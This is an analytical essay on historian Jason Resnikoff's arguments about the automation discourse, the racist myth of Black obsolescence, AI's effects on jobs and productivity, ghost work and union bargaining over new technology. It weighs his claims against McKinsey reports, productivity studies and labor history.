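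James Boggs hoped for Black liberation but accepted part of Ewbank's reasoning. He argued that employers had confined Black workers to the jobs white workers left behind, and that automation would now make them expendable, which would give them the strongest reason to lead a revolution. Huey Newton, who co-founded the Black Panther Party, largely adopted this analysis. But Boggs also wrote to Alice Mary Hilton, who coined the word "cyberculture", that all societies had once had slaves and that only the current stage of industry made "the slavery of jobs" unnecessary. Resnikoff thinks the automation discourse leads people to this position, which implies that nobody is to blame for degrading labor because civilization needed degraded labor until the machines came.

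A. Philip Randolph, who had organized the Pullman sleeping-car porters, avoided this conclusion. At the March on Washington in 1963, he spoke of automation as a real problem, but he thought workers improved bad jobs by gaining control over them. His union's motto was "Service not Servitude".

### Training for jobs that had moved

Black workers had good reason to fear unemployment. In New York alone, they lost 80,000 manufacturing jobs between 1960 and 1964. Resnikoff attributes such losses to causes including recession, discrimination, factories moving away and, in some industries, mechanization. The federal government responded mainly with job training. About a million people enrolled under a 1962 law and 600,000 finished, but a 1968 report found no evidence that the program had appreciably lowered unemployment.

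Meatpacking shows why training did so little. In 1959 the meatpacker Armour and two unions set up an Automation Committee to retrain or relocate workers who had supposedly lost their jobs to machines. Much of the new equipment was power tools that workers still held in their hands. The larger change was that meatpackers were moving from the unionized cities of the North to the rural South. Ralph Helstein, president of the packinghouse workers' union, said the training only left people unemployed "at a higher level of skill".

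Work on the lines continued at a faster pace. In the early 2000s, an official at Tyson Foods said automation had raised line speed from 70 animals a minute to 120. Vivian West, a Black poultry worker in the South, said the machinery made her job harder because it kept breaking down and the line ran so fast that her joints hurt.

### McKinsey's forecasts

Resnikoff begins and ends the article with the consulting firm McKinsey, which he says predicted that automation would hurt Black Americans, and Black men in particular, more than any other group. The firm's figures in *The future of work in black America* (Cook, Pinder and colleagues, 2019) are less dramatic. Cook and colleagues projected that by 2030 automation could displace 23.1 percent of Black workers, 22.4 percent of white workers and 25.5 percent of Hispanic or Latino workers. The rate was 24.8 percent for Black men, but 21.6 percent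 for Black women, which was slightly lower than for white workers as a whole. The gap between Black and white workers came to about 132,000 jobs. Cook and colleagues were also pessimistic because they expected Black workers to get a smaller share of new jobs.

Baboolall, Pinder and colleagues (2018), in *Automation and the future of the African American workforce*, had attributed the risk to the jobs Black workers held. More than half were in "support" roles, such as clerical and service work, where 53 percent of working time could be automated, compared with 31 percent in "directive" roles, such as managers and technicians. Their main remedy was retraining, which Resnikoff sees as a repeat of Hampton's answer. They also told companies to address bias in careers, a recommendation Resnikoff does not mention.

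The McKinsey reports contain a stronger objection to retraining than Resnikoff's. Cook and colleagues note that Black unemployment was twice the white rate even after controlling for education. If so, more education would leave much of the gap in place.

Like managers and consultants, Morial (2019) took the forecast seriously. As president of the National Urban League, he passed on the warning in *Automation Threatens The Future Of Black Workers In America*. In the 1960s, the league had used the federal training program to find apprenticeships for Black workers whom white craftsmen had shut out of their trades.

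Resnikoff ends by mocking the advice to "learn to code", which he had photographed on an advertisement in downtown Detroit. A year later, McKinsey's *The impact of generative AI on Black communities* (2023) warned that AI could automate many entry-level coding jobs and that it threatened higher-paid knowledge work more than earlier automation had. The firm still recommended reskilling, but now for "future-proof skills" instead of future-proof jobs.

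### Descent or resemblance

Resnikoff also argues that the racist myth shaped the automation discourse by giving it a model. In his account, managers who were used to calling Black workers unfit for the future could easily say the same of everyone. He considers the alternative, that mechanization itself produced the automation discourse and the myth played only a minor part. He replies that the timing suggests otherwise, since the myth arose in the early nineteenth century, more or less together with American industry.

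This timing fits both explanations. If the myth and the machines arrived together, the machines could have prompted the myth and then, a century later, the automation discourse. People had also made similar arguments without the myth. The English economist David Ricardo conceded in 1821 that machinery could make workers redundant, and he was not writing about Black Americans. Aristotle imagined that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Theobald's "modern Greeks" are closer to that older tradition than to Ewbank.

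Hampton's founder and the lawmakers of 1962 both offered training, an odd remedy for people whom employers refuse to hire. This shared remedy is better evidence than the dates that the later idea descended from the earlier one, but lawmakers could have chosen training independently because it required little of employers. To show descent, Resnikoff would need to find someone who connected the two, such as an official who modeled the 1962 program on Hampton. Ford is a promising place to look because it had concentrated Black workers in its foundries before one of its executives made "automation" a slogan. But employers who put Black workers in foundries said these workers suited the job, which is nearly the opposite of calling them obsolete.

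Aaron Benanav and the historian Lori Flores edited the journal issue in which the article appeared. In *Special Issue on Workers and Obsolescence* (2023), they call the causal claim provocative but do not say whether they accept it. They also write that new technologies often eliminate jobs but more rarely eliminate whole job categories, a view that attributes more of the job losses to machines than Resnikoff usually does.

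In another article in their issue, Terrell Orr describes how Florida's citrus growers faced strikes by Black and white farmworkers in the 1960s and threatened to replace them with mechanical harvesters. The machines kept breaking down, and by the 1980s the growers had given up on them and were hiring migrants for very low wages. Employers could evidently use the threat of obsolescence against white workers too, even without a working machine. This supports Resnikoff's account of what the threat was for, but it also means that managers could have learned to use it without borrowing it from the myth of Black obsolescence.

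## Artificial intelligence, unions and his recent work

Resnikoff returned to the automation discourse in "Whence Automation? The History (and Possible Futures) of a Concept", which he wrote with Salem Elzway of the University of Southern California for a special issue of *Labor* on labor and science. Nelson Lichtenstein, who had sat on Resnikoff's dissertation committee, interviewed them about it. According to the summary in LaborOnline's *Whence Automation*, he first asked how well the concept applied to other times and places, and whether employers had used it there. Playing devil's advocate, he also suggested that most employers now get more work out of people through personnel management than through machines, which would make Walmart a better guide to American work than General Motors.

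Resnikoff calls the excitement over AI the latest version of the automation discourse, so the concept has to apply outside the period in which it arose. In New Labor Forum, he traces the original discourse to strong unions and the postwar faith in technology, and neither condition holds today. About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, but only about 6 percent of private-sector workers do now. Many Americans are also wary of AI. Truthout (2026) quotes the Politico headline "Voters fear AI. Unions want the jobs."

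Employers may now have another audience, such as investors. In May 2026, economists at the Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labor movement, said there was probably some "AI-washing", which usually means that a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Employers would then be using "AI" as they once used "automation", even with no strong union to fight.

Little is public about Resnikoff's current research. He and Elzway discussed their research agendas with Lee Vinsel on the podcast Peoples & Things, but the episode description, New Books in Economics' *Salem Elzway and Jason Resnikoff on Automation*, does not describe them. In May 2026, his University of Groningen page listed two publications, "Whence Automation?" and the New Labor Forum article, and no current project. His latest dated statement appears to be his November 27, 2025, interview with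 Checa.

Since 2023 he has also written and spoken about AI several times. His CV lists a June 2023 Washington Post article whose title states his position, "AI Won't Kill Our Jobs--But It Will Make Them Worse".

### What "AI" refers to

Resnikoff wrote *AI Isn’t a Radical Technology*, an essay for The Nation, with R.H. Lossin, who writes about labor and technology. "Strictly speaking, AI is not a technology at all," they say (Lossin and Resnikoff, 2024). They point out that facial recognition, translation and scheduling programs may work quite differently, and that nobody calls everything with copper wire in it "wiring". They argue that the single name hides the many decisions people make in building such systems and using them to approve mortgages or sentence criminals. If software made parole violations easier to detect, for example, the public would see a technical improvement and might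 not notice that the state was punishing more people.

They also argue that the excitement is old. In 1946 Lord Mountbatten told British radio engineers that an "electronic brain" was about to bring "a revolution of the mind". Lossin and Resnikoff place this speech a year before the invention of the computer ENIAC, but ENIAC's builders had shown it to the public in February 1946. Mountbatten was therefore talking about a kind of machine that already existed, and he was largely right about its importance.

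Their point about the name was stronger in 2024 than it is now. A single large language model can now translate, write software, read images and draft contracts, so people who use one word for all these tasks are often talking about the same model. The political point doesn't depend on this, because a bank that rejects a mortgage application with the help of a general-purpose model has still chosen to reject it.

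Resnikoff's explanation of how language models work, in New Labor Forum, has two mistakes. He describes each node of a neural network as a program running a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Nodes do start with this calculation, but they then pass the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function turns every negative number into zero, so a node with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −1 has a sum of −1 and an output of 0.

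The nonlinear step lets a deep network represent complicated patterns. Without it, extra layers would be useless, because a layer that doubles a number followed by one that triples it does the same as a single layer that multiplies by six. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the network's final output, and individual nodes don't make predictions of their own as they would in a regression.

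He also mistakenly writes that human beings "pre-trained" ChatGPT by teaching and correcting it as it took in data. In pre-training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, and the text itself supplies the answer, so nobody has to label the data. Given "the cat sat on the", for example, the program adjusts its weights according to the probability it assigned to "mat". Most of the human teaching comes afterward, when people write sample answers and rank the model's replies.

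The Kenyan workers he mentions earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour labeling descriptions of murder, rape and child abuse to help OpenAI filter out such material. By several accounts, the work harmed them. It was not pre-training, however, and Resnikoff could have made a better argument about hidden labor by pointing out that pre-training relies on the writing of millions of people, most of whom nobody asked or paid.

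These mistakes make language models seem simpler than they are. *The left is missing out on AI*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, names The Nation among the places that repeated the idea of AI as autocomplete. The article grants that this was "maybe a defensible position" in 2023, but objects that predicting a word stops being simple when a system does it trillions of times in training. Lossin and Resnikoff had written that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5, a comparison that would lead readers to expect very little from later models.

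### Narrow tools and whole projects

In November 2025, Resnikoff told Checa that language models were "narrow tools", useful but not revolutionary. Mazeika and colleagues had introduced a good test of this claim a month earlier, in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and evaluators judged whether the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

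So when Resnikoff gave the interview, he was right that AI agents could rarely do a whole professional project. But "narrow" describes a tool's range, and the agents attempted projects that included architecture, animation and data analysis. They were broad but unreliable, and reliability can improve from one model to the next. He had already been less categorical in WorkingNation's *Will AI take your job?*, where he said that people once thought programming and screenwriting were safe from machines, but AI could now do "part of the job, if not the whole job".

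In New Labor Forum, Resnikoff also predicted that studios would split the writer's job in two, with some people writing prompts and others polishing the machine's drafts, both for less money. This prediction could still hold as agents improve. Suppose a client gives an agent 100 projects and it completes 40 to a professional standard. The client doesn't know which 40, so someone has to check all 100 and repair or redo the other 60, which is close to the "finisher" job Resnikoff describes. If a later agent completes 95, however, the client will need far fewer finishers, and his argument that employers divide jobs instead of abolishing them will be much harder to defend.

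### Hidden workers and faster workers

Resnikoff cites companies that credited machines with work people were doing. French supermarkets said that AI was spotting shoplifters, but workers in Madagascar were watching the security footage for 90 to 100 euros a month. Workers in the Philippines handled more than 70 percent of the orders that a "voice" system was supposedly taking at American drive-through restaurants. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call this hidden labor "ghost work".

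His best-known example, Amazon's Just Walk Out system, which let customers take goods from a store without stopping at a register, is weaker. Resnikoff writes that Amazon admitted its AI "actually consisted of workers in India" who watched footage and drew up the bills by hand, but Amazon never admitted that workers were the whole system. The Information had reported in April 2024 that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system and that they reviewed some 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this account, saying that the workers mainly labeled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of purchases. In both accounts, people were doing work that shoppers didn't know about.

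Ghost work is also weak evidence about the future. A drive-through system that needs help with 70 percent of its orders already handles the other 30 percent alone, and the workers' corrections can help engineers raise that share.

Resnikoff's argument about surveillance is stronger. He calls digital platforms "very effective bosses" and cites Amazon, which uses algorithms to push warehouse workers, and ride-hailing apps that speed up drivers. This claim doesn't depend on how capable language models are, because a program can time a worker without being able to do her job.

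Resnikoff draws partly on productivity studies when he discusses office work. One found that call-center workers with an AI assistant handled 14.2 percent more calls than colleagues without it. He says that such systems "compel workers to work faster" or deskill the work so that people outside the study can do it.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published the study in 2023 as *Generative AI at Work*. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company, where the assistant suggested replies in text chats with customers. With the assistant, agents resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour on average. The gain was 34 percent for the newest and least skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced. Customers were also more positive in the chats and agents were less likely to quit, which would be unexpected if the company had simply sped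 up the work.

The results fit his point about deskilling much better. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. That helps beginners, but it also gives the company less reason to pay for experience. The assistant had learned from the best agents' chats, and the company did not pay them for that. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did not set out to measure the effect on wages, so their study shows only how deskilling could happen.

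### Productivity and jobs

Resnikoff has also argued from national statistics, writing in Jacobin in March 2023 that if machines were rapidly replacing workers, labor productivity "should be skyrocketing", but its growth was below average. That was true at the time, since output per hour had fallen in 2022. Growth has since recovered, so he can no longer rely on this evidence. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that productivity rose more than 2 percent in 2024, slightly above the average since 1947, and the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 4.9 percent. A single quarter proves little, and the Economic Policy Institute economists still called AI's long-run effect on productivity highly uncertain in May 2026.

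Even then, the argument had a problem: Resnikoff counts slow productivity growth as evidence against replacement but does not count fast growth as evidence for it, because he says speedup may be the cause. Slow growth is also awkward for his own view, since people who work harder produce more per hour and a widespread speedup ought to raise productivity. Deskilling might not show up in the figures, because a company can save money by paying people less for the same output.

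The economist Anders Humlum told WorkingNation about an early study of Danish workers in eleven occupations, including journalists, programmers and office clerks. It found that chatbots had not changed their earnings or hours up to 2024. This supports Resnikoff's doubts that AI will replace workers, but it also shows no fall in pay. Pay records would not show whether the work had become faster or duller.

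Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first*, a review of studies of AI and jobs, cites work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they argue that rising interest rates fit the timing better.

Brynjolfsson, who had worked on the call-center study, saw "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. He did expect AI to affect entry-level jobs.

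If AI turns out to explain part of the decline in job postings, it will have caused a kind of harm that Resnikoff has written little about. The workers he writes about nearly always have jobs already, and they do more work for less pay. Graduates who are never hired have no job that an employer could make worse, and they can't file a grievance against a foreman.

The case of American telephone operators, who lost their jobs when callers began to dial for themselves, fits his argument better. The economist Daniel Gross told WorkingNation that, ten years later, the displaced operators were less likely to have a job, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Older operators did worst. Resnikoff's Washington Post title treats killing jobs and making them worse as alternatives, but replacing the operators with machines also left many of the women in worse work.

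Economists at the Economic Policy Institute view technology more favorably than Resnikoff does but reach a similar conclusion. They expect new machines to raise growth and say that who benefits depends mostly on policies and institutions. They call excess employer power the "root cause" of inequality and unemployment, and they recommend stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. Their argument explains well why a call-center company can keep most of the gains from an AI assistant, but it explains less well why the company might need fewer agents.

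### The right to say no

Resnikoff told Checa that unions should not only protect jobs but also seek a say over how work is done, including the power "to veto new technology". He suggests that workers imagine all technological change stopping today and ask how they would then organize their jobs. Some might find they needed a new machine, but he thinks most would ask for things like control over their time.

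This would be a large change for American unions. An opinion piece in Common Dreams describes their traditional approach as "effects bargaining", in which a union negotiates severance pay after a technology has eliminated the jobs. Bargaining over whether and how a company introduces the technology would give a union more control, and a veto would give it more still.

Resnikoff's main recent example is the Writers Guild of America's 148-day strike in 2023. Writers feared that studios would reduce them to reworking AI-written scripts, as the Los Angeles Times' *The writers strike is only the beginning* (2023) also reported. AI was far from their only grievance. In Data Workers' Inquiry's *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here*, a screenwriter who took part recalls that streaming had already damaged pay and conditions before ChatGPT existed. The Guild's board included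 AI in the negotiations, and the screenwriter used a joke on a picket sign to get other strikers talking about it.

Resnikoff's assessment of the Guild's gains has varied. With Lossin, he wrote that the Guild had won "a significant amount of control" over AI. Later in 2024 he wrote that the gains were limited to credits and pay, and in 2025 he called them a "half measure". Elzway, who advised the Guild during the strike, was more impressed and found the contract's language of workers' control surprisingly strong.

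The contract supports Elzway on one important point, because it goes beyond protecting credits and pay and bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. But studios may still use the software themselves. "Half measure" seems about right, since individual writers can refuse to use the software but the Guild cannot keep it out of the industry.

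After World War II, Harry Bridges, who led the West Coast dockworkers' union, at first resisted shipping containers but later accepted them in exchange for generous retirement benefits. Resnikoff treats this as a rare success, but it disadvantaged the "B-men", a lower class of dockworkers who did some of the hardest work, did not qualify for the benefits and had little say in the deal.

The packinghouse workers' union made a similar trade, accepting power tools in return for somewhat better pensions and the right to transfer to other plants. The union fell apart as the industry changed. Resnikoff attributes much of the difference between unions to how they thought about technology, but geography probably mattered too. Shipping companies need ports, and Bridges' union covered ports along the whole coast, whereas meatpacking companies could move to the rural South.

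Amazon shows how serious this problem still is. Resnikoff says that when workers organized a warehouse in Quebec, the company shut it down. Amazon closed all its warehouses in the province in 2025 and denied that the union was the reason. Resnikoff concludes that unions will have to organize along whole supply chains, which he admits is much harder.

He is less clear about what governments should do. Lossin and Resnikoff wrote that regulating AI would not bring the change they wanted, and that calls for regulation help the industry by implying that its products are truly intelligent. By 2025 he was asking who would act on technology if unions did not negotiate and "the state doesn't step in to plan or regulate". These positions are consistent if he opposes rules that treat AI as a machine out of control and supports rules that restrict employers, but he has not said this explicitly.

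Unions disagree about AI, so giving workers a veto would leave open which workers should hold it. Truthout describes how National Nurses United and the flight attendants' union backed a bill in 2026 to pause data center construction, while the electrical workers' union asked its members to oppose any ban because they would lose construction jobs.

The American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a center to train teachers in AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said AI "holds tremendous promise but huge challenges". In 1957, Sylvia Gottlieb of the Communications Workers of America warned other union officials not to become known as "weepers" about automation and advised them to acknowledge its "tremendous benefits". Lois Weiner, a teacher and union activist, told Truthout that unions should contest the idea that AI is inevitable, which is almost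 exactly Resnikoff's view.

Even if machines become more capable, it doesn't follow that employers should be the ones to choose them. But more capable machines could make it harder for workers to win any say in the choice. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a studio or call center that can get most of its work from software needs them less. The Economic Policy Institute economists proposed redistributing ownership of AI and of the businesses that profit from it if they turned out to be wrong and AI did cause unprecedented job losses. People would then have a claim on the machines even if they no longer worked with them.
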